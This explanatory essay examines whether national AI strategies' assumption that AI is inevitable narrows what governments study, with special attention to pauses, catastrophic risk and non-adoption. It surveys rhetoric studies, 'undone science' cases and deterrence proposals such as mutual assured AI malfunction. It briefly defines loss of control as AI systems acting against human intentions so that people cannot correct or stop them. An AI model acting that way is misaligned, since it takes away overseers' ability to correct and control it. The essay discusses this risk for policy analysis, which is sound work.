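# How Inevitability Assumptions in National AI Strategies Shape Which Risks Get Studied

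## National AI strategies and the assumption that AI is inevitable

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out its goals for artificial intelligence (AI) and, usually, the measures and funding it hopes will achieve them. Canada issued one in 2017, and about 95 countries had done so by the end of 2025. Researchers who study these strategies report that many present AI as something that will arrive whatever anyone decides. The inevitability assumption, whether stated or implied, is that companies and states will build and adopt powerful AI regardless of what a government does. It is disputed whether this assumption also steers governments away from studying certain dangers and choices. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "strategy", "inevitable" and "study" can each mean several things.

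### What a strategy is and who writes it

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) quotes a common definition from a 2019 report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It describes strategies as "guiding policies to set strategic vision and approaches to AI", with priorities, goals and sometimes a roadmap. The definition in Our World in Data's *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)*, a widely used dataset, is narrower. It requires a strategy to communicate "the objective of supporting the development of AI" while maximising its benefits for society. Under that definition, a government paper that argued for holding AI back would not count as an AI strategy, so a collection based on it may leave out some of the documents most relevant to a study of restraint.

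Various official bodies write national AI strategies. The *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the plans of 54 countries within a set of 213 documents, which included papers by departments, ministries, national commissions and specially appointed advisory bodies. People outside government often help with the drafting. In September 2025 Canada's AI minister set up a task force of academics, industry figures and civil-society experts to help renew the country's strategy, and a 30-day public consultation opened the next month, according to Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). Pressure to write a strategy can also come from abroad. The European Commission's coordinated plan of December 2018 required every member state to have one by the middle of 2019, a deadline that several missed.

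Bucher and her co-authors read 22 European strategies and observed three drafting committees over six months. They concluded that drafters choose their rhetoric deliberately and write for the public as well as for officials. A line in a strategy about AI's unstoppable advance may therefore be meant to rouse readers rather than to state a forecast on which the government has based its plans.

### How many countries have one

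The fullest count of national AI strategies is in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which covers 205 states, including some outside the United Nations. The number of countries with a national strategy rose from 49 at the end of 2020 to 68 at the end of 2022. By the end of 2025, there were 95 published strategies, covering a little under half of the world's states. Another 30 were in preparation, and governments had called for 5 more. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries also have regional strategies.

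Other counts differ widely. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, gives more than 80 countries by mid-2025, while Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, give over 60. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, found 56 countries in their own database with what they class as a flagship strategy. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts 89 strategies by the end of 2023 in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025). Combined with Faveri and Bhasin's series, that figure would imply 21 new strategies in 2023 and only six in the next two years. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records continued adoption in 2024 and 2025, so UNCTAD was probably counting different things from Faveri and Bhasin. Most writers name Canada's strategy as the first, but Singh and colleagues begin with an American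 research plan from 2016.

Poorer countries account for much of the recent growth in national AI strategies. At the end of 2023, only 6 of the 89 national strategies UNCTAD had counted came from the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. In 2024, emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies, by Stanford HAI's count. Africa's early strategies came from Mauritius in 2018, Egypt in 2020, and Rwanda and Tunisia in 2022, according to the OECD. Egypt has since revised its strategy, and Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay launched updated ones in 2025.

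What a national AI strategy covers depends partly on when it was written. Azin and Zandhessami describe three waves: early strategies focused on scientific leadership and industry; those from 2018 to 2020 added ethics, jobs and public services; and those since 2021 include more on managing risk. If a 2019 strategy doesn't mention a danger, that is weak evidence about what the same government thinks today.

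### Strategies, laws, risk registers and budgets

Most national AI strategies promote AI. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 of them and found support for national AI research in 71 and for ethical use of AI in 68. Radu compared 25 countries closely and concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates. Governments can set out restrictions and disaster plans in other documents.

Unlike a national AI strategy, a law binds people and gives courts something to enforce. Canada's bill to regulate AI, introduced in 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, while the second phase of the country's national strategy still had money to spend on research institutes, industry clusters and standards. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI in every member state since February 2025, regardless of each country's own strategy.

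A government's risk register lists hazards such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, usually with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each would be. Civil-protection officials keep it so that departments can prepare. An AI hazard could appear in the register but not in the national AI strategy, because different officials write the two documents for different purposes.

A research budget records where money goes. Stanford HAI tracks strategies, legislation and public spending separately, and warns that its map of strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress". It reports that the United States put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, but that total covers all kinds of work and doesn't measure spending on risk.

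A country's classification also depends on which of its policy papers is used. Antoine and Chalmers classified the United States by its 2025 AI Action Plan, but note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed it elsewhere on their map. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), a public repository, lists policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and a single government may have many.

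### Four meanings of "inevitable"

"AI is inevitable" can express at least four claims. The examples in the table are made up.

| Claim | Made-up example | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it | "Within twenty years some company or state will have AI that outperforms people at most work." | What will happen |
| Nobody can stop it | "No law, treaty or alliance could now halt the development of AI." | The power of all actors together |
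| Our country cannot stop it | "Whatever our parliament decides, the big laboratories abroad will carry on." | The power of one government |
| Our country must adopt it | "We have no choice but to bring AI into every ministry, school and hospital." | What the country ought to do |

"Someone will build it" is a forecast, and a forecast can come true because the people who could prevent the event choose not to. A newspaper that predicts a town will get a bypass has not shown that the council is unable to refuse one. So the forecast does not imply that nobody can stop AI, or that our country cannot. If our country hosts leading developers or makes the chips they need, the forecast may depend on a guess about what our own government will choose. Nor does the forecast imply that our country must adopt the result. A minister may be certain that a foreign company will build software to grade school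 essays, and still keep it out of the schools.

If nobody can stop AI, then a single country cannot stop it either. The reverse does not follow, because a state that can do nothing alone may achieve something by treaty. The claim that a country must adopt AI is a judgement about drawbacks and values, so facts about other people's power cannot settle it alone. It also depends on the premise that going without AI would be worse than using it. Competition can partly support that premise, since a firm or an army may suffer if its rivals have better tools. But the size of that loss has to be measured, and it surely differs between a port, a court and a primary school.

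Policy writing tends to merge the forecast that AI will advance with a duty to adapt to it. Bucher and colleagues find that AI policy documents often describe AI development as inevitable, accelerating and internationally competitive, so that it looks like an external force to which public bodies, firms and citizens must adapt. UNCTAD comes close to stating such a duty when it tells developing countries that they "need to quickly set and implement AI strategies". It reasons that the policies of large economies have effects across borders, and that the paths others have set may not suit poorer countries. Taken strictly, this is a duty to plan, and a plan could include reasons for declining some uses, though the same report also recommends ways to speed up adoption.

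One can also assume that AI will spread without assuming what its results will be. Iida and colleagues write that "the positive outcomes of AI are not inevitable", and they give governments the task of limiting harm during the transition to a society that uses AI.

### Three possible omissions

If the inevitability assumption narrows what governments study, three subjects are the likeliest to go missing.

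Pause options are worked-out plans for deliberately halting or slowing AI development beyond some level, either by one actor or by agreement among several. A government convinced that nobody can stop AI has no reason to spend staff time on these plans, but one convinced only that it cannot stop AI by itself still has a reason to study agreements with others.

Catastrophic-risk analysis deals with harm on the scale of mass death, or with a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The assumption that AI is inevitable should encourage this kind of analysis, because an official who expects someone to build dangerous AI has a motive to find out what it could do. If the analysis is missing, the assumption alone cannot explain why. There would have to be another factor, such as talk of a race leaving no time or money for anything else.

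Non-adoption scenarios are detailed futures in which a country, a sector or a public declines to use some kind of AI. The reasons may be unrelated to catastrophe. For example, the tool may cost too much, patients may refuse it, or judges may think it unfair. The claim "our country must adopt it" is the one relevant to these scenarios.

Each subject needs its own test because a government can study one and ignore the others. For example, it could model an AI-assisted epidemic in detail without studying what would be lost in a pause. It could also explore a treaty on the most powerful systems while pressing every ministry to adopt existing ones.

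Existing comparisons of strategies are of limited help. Radu sorted her 25 strategies under eight headings, including public-sector adoption, ethics, regulation, public investment and workforce skills. Antoine and Chalmers scored theirs on eight themes, from growth and innovation to climate. Neither list has a separate heading for any of the three subjects, so a strategy that discussed a pause at length could look much like one that ignored it. The readiness index includes public-sector adoption of AI as one of its six pillars, so a country that deliberately kept AI out of its public services would presumably score lower.

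### From a sentence in a text to funded research

Several steps separate the mention of a risk in a government document from paid research on it. Take loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. A government mentions the risk when it names it in a text. It analyses the risk when officials or advisers work out how it could happen, how likely it is and what might prevent it. It assigns the risk when it makes a particular office responsible for it, and it funds the work when money for staff, grants or contracts arrives. Singh and colleagues combine much of this into a single measure, "policy depth", which covers the range of issues a country addresses and the institutions and money it commits to them. Keeping the steps separate is better for examining what governments study, because a government can take one step without taking the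 next.

National AI strategies often mention issues without funding work on them. Iida and colleagues find that dedicated AI funding "remains a gap in many settings", even as strategies multiply. Faveri and Bhasin see a similar weakness in how strategies treat ethics. Nearly all endorse ethical AI, but far fewer agree on the human-rights goals or public participation that would make the endorsement meaningful. Analysis can also go unused because no office takes it up. In their review of earlier work on foresight, the organised study of possible futures, Azin and Zandhessami report that few such exercises connect their findings to policy instruments. They blame short policy cycles and the separation of foresight teams from the people who plan implementation.

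A risk's absence from a national strategy also does not prove that research on it goes unfunded. Nearly all countries promise general support for AI research, and their ordinary grants may pay for work on dangers that their strategies never name. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It compares a national plan to the pitch of a used-car seller who may refuse to give a warranty, and it checks what governments wrote against other evidence about each country. That evidence supported statements about research and data, but not democracies' statements about using AI in public services. The plans contained few deliberate statements about algorithmic ethics and AI governance, though the other evidence showed support for both.

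Even finding a gap at every link would not show what caused the gaps. Critics claim that inevitability language crowds out other options or risks, leaving them without attention, staff or money. Texts alone cannot establish this, and Bucher and colleagues say that their material does not let them trace effects on anyone's behaviour.

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether national AI strategies neglect some risks because they assume AI is inevitable. Critics of the assumption say it narrows the futures officials consider, which keeps catastrophic risks and the options of pausing or refusing AI off the research agenda. Defenders reply that it is prudent to plan for powerful AI, and that a government expecting it has more reason to study its dangers. A third group attributes the missing risks to other causes, such as the strategies' economic purpose, a shortage of expertise or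 doubt about the risks themselves.

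## The case that inevitability language narrows what governments study

Critics of the inevitability assumption argue that official language about AI helps shape the future it describes. A government that tells its public AI is coming regardless treats as settled a question it could have left open. Scholars have documented this language through close readings of national strategies, but the best support for the claim that it affects research comes from the sociology of science and from cases unrelated to AI.

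### Three steps in four countries' strategies

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They included any document that a sitting government had labelled and published as an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, as long as it contained some measures for steering AI. The 14 documents varied widely in kind, and included China's 2017 development plan, a summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a French government web page. They made an exception to the date range for one American document from June 2021 because a new administration had just taken office.

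They first read every document closely, regardless of country, and noted its themes. Then they grouped the themes into a few rhetorical building blocks and worked out how these fit together as a story. They paid more attention to how the arguments were constructed than to announcements about funding or regulation.

Their main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, which the science-studies scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary differs from a forecast because it describes a future that people want as well as expect. Jasanoff and Kim also tie imaginaries to state power, since governments choose priorities and distribute funding.

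Bareis and Katzenbach found the same three-step story in all four countries, starting with the claim that AI is inevitable. Drafters present AI either as a break with all earlier history or as the next in a line of great inventions. According to China's 2017 plan, AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Macron said at the Collège de France in March 2018 that the revolution was not 50 or 60 years away but "happening today". At a White House summit two months later, an American official placed AI in a tradition that ran from American oil to American medicine. In Bareis and Katzenbach's reading, both portrayals make technology look like a force with its own momentum, to which people can only adapt.

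National strategies also present AI as necessary because rivals have it. China's strategy states that "AI has become a new focus of international competition", and Germany's high-tech strategy warns that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The Pentagon's strategy summary goes furthest, warning that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaken its alliances and lower its standard of living. Once a government has tied AI to the survival of the whole society, going without it stops looking like an option, whether or not competition really leaves so little choice.

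The last step of the argument is that the future is uncertain, so leaders must act. The Chinese plan states, "We must strengthen organizational leadership", and calls for officials to proceed "with a spirit of hammering nails". Macron told his listeners they could count on him to build a European renaissance. Fear serves this purpose as well as hope does. A leader who warns of vanishing jobs or an arms race can pose as the person who will prevent the worst, and people may then accept measures they would otherwise resist.

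Bareis and Katzenbach call this turn to leadership a "somewhat inconsistent departure" from what precedes it. It is hard to see what a president could do about a historical force sweeping over every society, so if a president can shape AI, at least some of what happens is a matter of choice. In practice, the drafters let leaders choose how their country will use AI, but not whether to use it.

The four countries differed a great deal in how they approached AI. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethical standards, while France wanted AI for medicine and clean transport. The United States promised growth through free markets. China planned to use AI to monitor public safety and maintain social stability.

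This gap between "how" and "whether" is the part of the article most relevant to what governments study. It suggests that officials will pay for research on using AI well, but that research on declining to use it will have no obvious sponsor. Bareis and Katzenbach make a similar point near the end by quoting Julia Powles, who complained that the aim is always to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all".

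### From expectation to money to institutions

The article's boldest claim is that governments help bring about the future they call inevitable. Sociologists call this a performative effect, in which a prediction changes what people do in ways that make it come true. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a sequence that begins with talk and ends in what they call lock-in, when changing course has become very hard.

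When a head of government announces that AI will transform the economy, the announcement creates an expectation that draws attention, guides other people's plans and makes investment look sensible, even if the technology does not work yet.

Governments fund AI research and business development and set principles and rules for how AI is used, so they can act on a prediction that AI will be everywhere in ways a newspaper cannot. Bareis and Katzenbach therefore see national strategies as the point where visions turn into projects, infrastructure and organisations.

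The new organisations then influence later decisions. Suppose a government founds an institute for AI in public services, and some years later a minister wonders whether courts should use AI to help set bail. The minister will probably ask the institute. Its staff know how to build such a system and make it fairer, but they may never have studied how courts could manage without one. This can happen without anyone suppressing the alternative, because the government funded only one kind of expertise.

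Finally, the promise becomes an obligation because politicians who have staked their reputations on AI need results to show industry and voters. Bareis and Katzenbach borrow an idea from the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who observed that an option can become a promise, then a requirement, and then a necessity. By then the original claim of inevitability looks correct, partly because the government's own spending has made it so.

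The article's discussion is more careful than its abstract. The abstract states that the strategies "yield a performative lock-in function". The discussion says that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects" and describes the route from talk to technology as "anything but a linear progression", with resistance, patent disputes and changes of government expected along the way.

The lock-in account explains some omissions better than others. A government that has built its reputation on AI has a reason not to fund studies that might recommend a pause or find that schools do better without the software it has bought. It has much less reason to avoid studying an AI-assisted epidemic, since a frightening scenario supports the call for leadership. The strongest version of the argument therefore predicts that officials will study the dangers a national AI programme can promise to manage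 and neglect those for which the most obvious remedy is to stop. Loss of control could easily be among the neglected dangers. This prediction fits what Bareis and Katzenbach write about fear and leadership, though they do not make it, and it is more plausible than the claim that inevitability language hides every serious risk.

### What drafters told researchers

Bareis and Katzenbach had to infer what drafters intended from the texts, whereas Bucher and colleagues also interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write or publicise strategies. One of the researchers was also a member of the drafting committees they observed. Their 22 documents come from 21 European countries, because Finland produced two, and run to 1,068 pages published between September 2017 and February 2020.

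Interviewees repeatedly described strategies as a way to legitimise later action by presenting AI as both inevitable and guided by values. On this account, a strategy authorises policies, investments and rules that the government has not yet worked out. One adviser said that the drafters had only very general goals and wanted to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled a president who "imposed the rhetoric", and a strategy that played on the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution.

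If this is right, a drafter who wants a mandate can call AI inevitable to dismiss the objection that the country could wait or do without it. The drafter then doesn't have to argue against the objection or study what the country would lose by waiting.

Bucher and her co-authors also studied how the strategies appeal to readers' emotions. Drafters repeatedly place warnings next to promises. The Belgian strategy opens with "We live in exciting times" and soon adds that the country is "at risk of falling behind". The harms quoted from the strategies include mass unemployment, recruitment software that favours men, breaches of privacy and the emigration of skilled workers. The researchers scored the sentences by computer and found that most were neutral or positive, though Austria's and Iceland's strategies were noticeably more negative than the others.

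The strategies discuss things that could go wrong, but they usually promise that well-designed AI will avoid them. The authors describe the tone as "comply or perish".

The interviews deserve some caution because there were only three, and the researchers used them for context and to check their interpretations, not as primary data. The statement about framing AI as inevitable is also the researchers' own summary. The adviser they quote in support talks about general goals and a political mandate but doesn't mention inevitability.

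The same interviews suggest another reason for leaving out the worst cases. One adviser complained that media "hysteria" about AI had become unbearable, and the researchers concluded that drafters wanted to calm the public as well as mobilise it. An official intent on calming the public might cut a paragraph on catastrophe even if he thought AI could easily be stopped.

Drafters also borrow from each other. Bucher and colleagues found the same storylines in country after country, and they cite Guenduez and Mettler's suggestion that governments repeat each other to avoid blame, since a minister who repeats what everyone else has written is hard to criticise. This borrowing slightly weakens the evidence that officials believe what the 22 strategies say, because the similar language in them didn't arise independently.

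### How a question goes unstudied

Sociologists of science offer one explanation of how a sentence in a strategy could keep a study from being funded. They use the term "undone science" for research that outside groups consider valuable but that nobody funds or finishes. *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002), an early version of this work, says that socially relevant subjects often go understudied because there is "no group with both money and interest in them". It lists cultural blinders, the exclusion of affected people from science policy, and momentum and lock-in among the possible causes.

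On this view, a question can go unstudied even if no one forbids studying it. Research is expensive, and powerful groups set the priorities of both public and private funders. Research therefore tends to follow the assumptions and interests of its funders.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes four cases, one of which closely resembles the AI argument. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the American and Canadian governments, proposed that industry give up most major uses of chlorine. Many chlorinated chemicals had turned out to be poisonous and long-lasting. Regulators tested such chemicals one at a time and restricted only those proven harmful. The campaigners replied that regulators could never test all of the tens of thousands of these chemicals and should presume the whole class dangerous.

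Jeff Howard, one of the co-authors, interviewed 27 people involved in the dispute and read the documents on both sides. He found that the industry regarded chlorine chemistry as technologically and economically inevitable. From that standpoint, research on alternatives could have only an ideological motive. One supporter of the industry called the proposal "a veiled attempt to return to a pre-industrial Eden".

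The research was technically feasible, but it lacked money and trained specialists because the industry had put its effort into chlorine for a century. Even an insider at the commission who opposed the phase-out thought the world could live without chlorine, but said this would not happen because people were "captives of our past". The commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the idea in the mid-1990s.

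Similar incentives apply to AI. A company that builds AI has nothing to gain from a detailed plan for a pause, and a ministry whose job is to promote AI has little use for one. Campaigners may want such a plan but seldom have the money for years of modelling and legal work. The dispute over what to test also has a parallel in AI, since a government that assesses one application at a time may never ask whether a whole class of systems should exist.

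Another of the four cases shows that money alone may not fix the problem. Residents next to chemical plants in Louisiana wanted to know what they breathed in when a plant flared or had an accident, so they collected short air samples in cheap devices called buckets. Regulators often sampled for a full day, every sixth day, and compared averages with a legal standard. After residents of Norco found high concentrations of toxic compounds, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in 2002. But the company also measured long-term averages, so its data did not capture the short peaks that had worried the residents. A government could likewise spend heavily on AI safety and still fail to examine the option of not adopting a system, if every project it funds assumes that the system will be used.

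Researchers can also abandon questions before anyone applies for funding. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities in depth about work they had avoided. Formal bans explained some of this avoidance, but more often the researchers had seen a colleague get into trouble and decided to avoid similar work. Some alcoholism specialists, for instance, avoided trials that would teach patients to drink in moderation, because much of the public considers that goal taboo.

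Something similar could happen in a government department. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of texts by AI executives, found that stories of unstoppable progress can serve to dismiss calls for caution as "anti-progress". Bareis and Katzenbach mention a similar label, "reactionary Luddism". A ministry economist who expects such a label may never suggest estimating the cost of a pause, leaving no rejected proposal for a later researcher to find. This is conjecture, because Kempner and her colleagues interviewed academics in other fields. Much of the pressure in their study came from activists and lay groups, which shows that social movements can block research as well as demand it.

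Frickel and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from their cases. They call the pull of powerful interests "only a tendency", and three of their four examples come from environmental and health science. Woodhouse and his co-authors admit that nobody can prove that a society's research is unbalanced, because nobody knows the correct balance.

The chlorine case is an imperfect guide to AI because the companies that called chlorine inevitable also profited from it. It is therefore unclear from this case whether the belief or the profits kept the alternatives from being studied. If it was the profits, more careful wording in AI strategies would change very little.

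### Gaps in the evidence

The argument is coherent, but its central link remains untested. Bareis and Katzenbach infer lock-in from earlier theory and from the governments' funding of their visions, but they did not trace any budget from a strategy to a laboratory. Bucher and her co-authors leave to future research whether narratives of inevitability "narrow or expand political debate about alternative AI futures", which is close to the question in dispute.

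Close reading also lacks a comparison group. Both teams read government AI strategies, but neither compared them with papers that avoid the language of inevitability or with strategies for other technologies. Bareis and Katzenbach suspect that their scheme would fit nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, but leave others to check. If officials described nanotechnology as unstoppable and still funded thorough work on its dangers and on doing without it, the language alone could not explain the gaps in what governments study about AI.

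How much inevitability the quoted passages express is also debatable. The Chinese sentence about changing the world is a forecast of large effects, and the Pentagon's warning is a claim that the country must adopt AI. Neither is a claim that nobody could stop AI. Macron goes on to say "we have to choose" in the speech passage that Bareis and Katzenbach use to illustrate inevitability. They would reply, reasonably, that the effect comes from the whole story and not from single sentences, but that leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. They do not report how often each theme appears, so readers cannot tell whether a theme dominates a document or takes up one page of it.

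The two studies are not fully independent. Both received money from the same Norwegian research project on algorithmic accountability, both use the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, and both cover France and Germany. Bucher and colleagues also cite the earlier article as part of their starting point. The studies' agreement is still some evidence, because Bucher and colleagues examined far more countries, but agreement between teams with different assumptions would have been stronger evidence.

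Also, apart from the one American document from 2021, neither study used anything published after 2020. Governments have had much more reason to think about very capable systems since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Researchers could better test the prediction of selective attention by rating a set of strategies for inevitability language, then counting the studies each government commissioned over the next few years on pauses, non-adoption and catastrophic risks. They would need to control for national wealth, the size of the AI industry and the date of the strategy. If strategies with stronger inevitability language were followed by fewer studies of restraint but just as many studies of manageable dangers, the results would support the critics.

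### Work on newer texts

Recent studies in the same tradition have mostly moved to other kinds of text. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025) develops the theory further but still draws its civilian strategies from the same four countries. Bareis now describes governments as sources of hype that "strategically narrow down future trajectories", although one would expect them to act as watchdogs.

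Bareis's most concrete example comes from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the German delegation proposed a definition that made "the ability to learn and develop self-awareness" an indispensable attribute of such a weapon. Delegations could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed. Bareis argues that treating machines as if they had minds made it much harder to discuss the legal and political consequences. This is a good example of official language hindering discussion of a serious risk, although the problem was fantasy about machine minds more than a belief that the weapons were inevitable. Bareis also stresses that governments face pressures from elections, economic growth, military rivalry and their own constitutions, so he does not attribute everything to rhetoric.

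Other researchers have studied companies and advocates. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines corporate writing about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. It attributes the exclusion of other futures to how companies tell the story, since they rarely argue openly against the alternatives.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity; one from the investor Marc Andreessen; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. The paper concludes that all three camps treat the path of AI as fixed and so narrow the debate about governing it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's own findings that the first manifesto calls for an international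 effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development and that the third treats refusing a harmful system as a real choice. The comparison also provides little evidence about governments, since it covers only one text from each camp.

The closest recent match to the critics' claim comes from the United States Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the hearings and identifies "AI is Inevitable" as an understanding that participants shared. Industry representatives suggested that limiting existing technology would be impossible, and others described future advances as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal used the idea to argue that pausing or curbing AI was not feasible. According to the paper, the assumption makes a legislator's job easier in many ways.

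Two of the witnesses, the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, so the alternative was known at the hearing. Blumenthal did what the critics describe, setting aside one of the three neglected subjects on the ground that AI cannot be stopped. But he was giving his view of legislation, not writing a national strategy or deciding what research to fund. He may also have first judged that a pause could never pass Congress, and then cited inevitability to explain that judgment.

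## The case for planning on AI's arrival

People who defend planning on AI's arrival usually start from what other countries will do. If rivals are going to build powerful AI anyway, they argue, a government should put its analysts to work on the consequences. The argument has four steps:

- Rival states and companies will keep building more powerful AI.
- One country's restraint will not change that outcome.
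- Governments have few people who can analyse advanced AI.
- Those people should therefore study how to live with powerful AI, and leave aside whether to have it.

Frost's short commentary *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that China and Russia "will not slow their AI engineering programs because of Western concerns", so Western restraint would put the West at a disadvantage without prompting similar restraint elsewhere. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of this argument that also appealed to safety. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution, whereas a healthy lead for democracies would leave a margin for error. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down, so a government persuaded by Aschenbrenner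 has a reason to study when and how to pause.

There is good evidence that the leading states intend to keep developing AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) point to American export controls on advanced chips and to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Their report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, was published by the Centre for Future Generations and the European arm of RAND, an American non-profit that advises governments. They write that whether to race "remains a policy choice and not a law of nature". They also note that Chinese officials talk less about winning a race than about economic benefits, and that critics worry talk of a race could bring one about.

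The effect of one country's restraint would depend heavily on the country. According to Negele and colleagues, the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5%. A halt in Europe would therefore have little effect, while one in the United States would idle most of that capacity and surely delay powerful AI, though it might not prevent it.

Restraint can also have effects unrelated to AI's arrival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they feel threatened enough by American AI, and that the United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. But a country could restrain its use of AI in this way while building it as fast as it can.

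Analysts are scarce, at least in Europe. Negele and colleagues want a proposed EU team to be free to pay several times the normal EU salary, because it would otherwise struggle to recruit AI specialists. But the shortage doesn't determine which questions a government should drop. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which covered a whole continent's economy, relied on 11 dedicated Commission staff and a number of outside academics. Fewer people could presumably do a first study of what a pause would involve.

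### The criticism of a moratorium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a moratorium even though they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

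The moratorium they criticise would stop AI development either immediately or when tests found a hazardous ability, such as skill at hacking. They object that armed forces want exactly these abilities, so a test that revealed one would tempt a government to continue. A treaty would achieve little without a way to check compliance, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. They also expect some states to break a treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

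They also reject leaving developers unrestricted, arguing that this would let dangerous abilities spread to terrorists. They reject a national project to monopolise superintelligence as well, because it would alarm rivals and give them strong reason to sabotage it.

In place of all three, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means investing enough not to fall behind. They call the deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of the system, and will therefore try to disable the project.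 As Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument, the state could use cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Because each state knows this, it holds back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that verification and jointly controlled off-switches could make the standoff more stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would stop voluntarily, but they don't claim that nobody can stop AI. MAIM works only if states can stop each other's most dangerous projects, and the fear of being stopped is supposed to keep states from starting them.

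Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, also doubts the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold marks the dangerous moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, MAIM shares a weakness with the moratorium, because both depend on each side knowing how far the other has progressed.

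Mazarr's alternative depends above all on a society that can withstand AI-caused harm. It also includes pledges between countries not to attack each other's AI programmes, and better intelligence about what rivals are building. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling behind, so the "mutual restraint" he recommends would limit attacks and the use of AI but not its development.

### Countries that build no frontier models

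The claim that restraint changes nothing is close to true for most countries, because they host no company that builds frontier models, the most capable models of the day. On this view, they can only prepare for powerful AI.

Negele and colleagues apply this reasoning to Europe. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. After reviewing about 300 sources, they report that European models trail American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months and that EU start-ups attract only 6% of the world's venture funding for AI. One of Europe's few strong sources of leverage is the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that leverage could invite retaliation. Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six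 months, covering prosperity and sovereignty, readiness for rapid change, and international stability.

A newer Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), covers middle powers in general. It sorts possible futures by how fast AI advances and how far the best systems outperform cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. Something like this happened briefly in June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, which it had just extended to institutions in 15 partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. The paper advises governments to hedge, keep their options open and find points in the supply chain where others depend on them.

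The cut-off supports the small-country argument, because the partner countries had no say in it. It also counts against the view that nobody can stop AI, since a government hosting the developers restricted their models with an order. And it gives countries that import AI a practical reason to study non-adoption. A ministry that relies on an American model may lose access to it at short notice, and it would help to know beforehand how to do the work without it.

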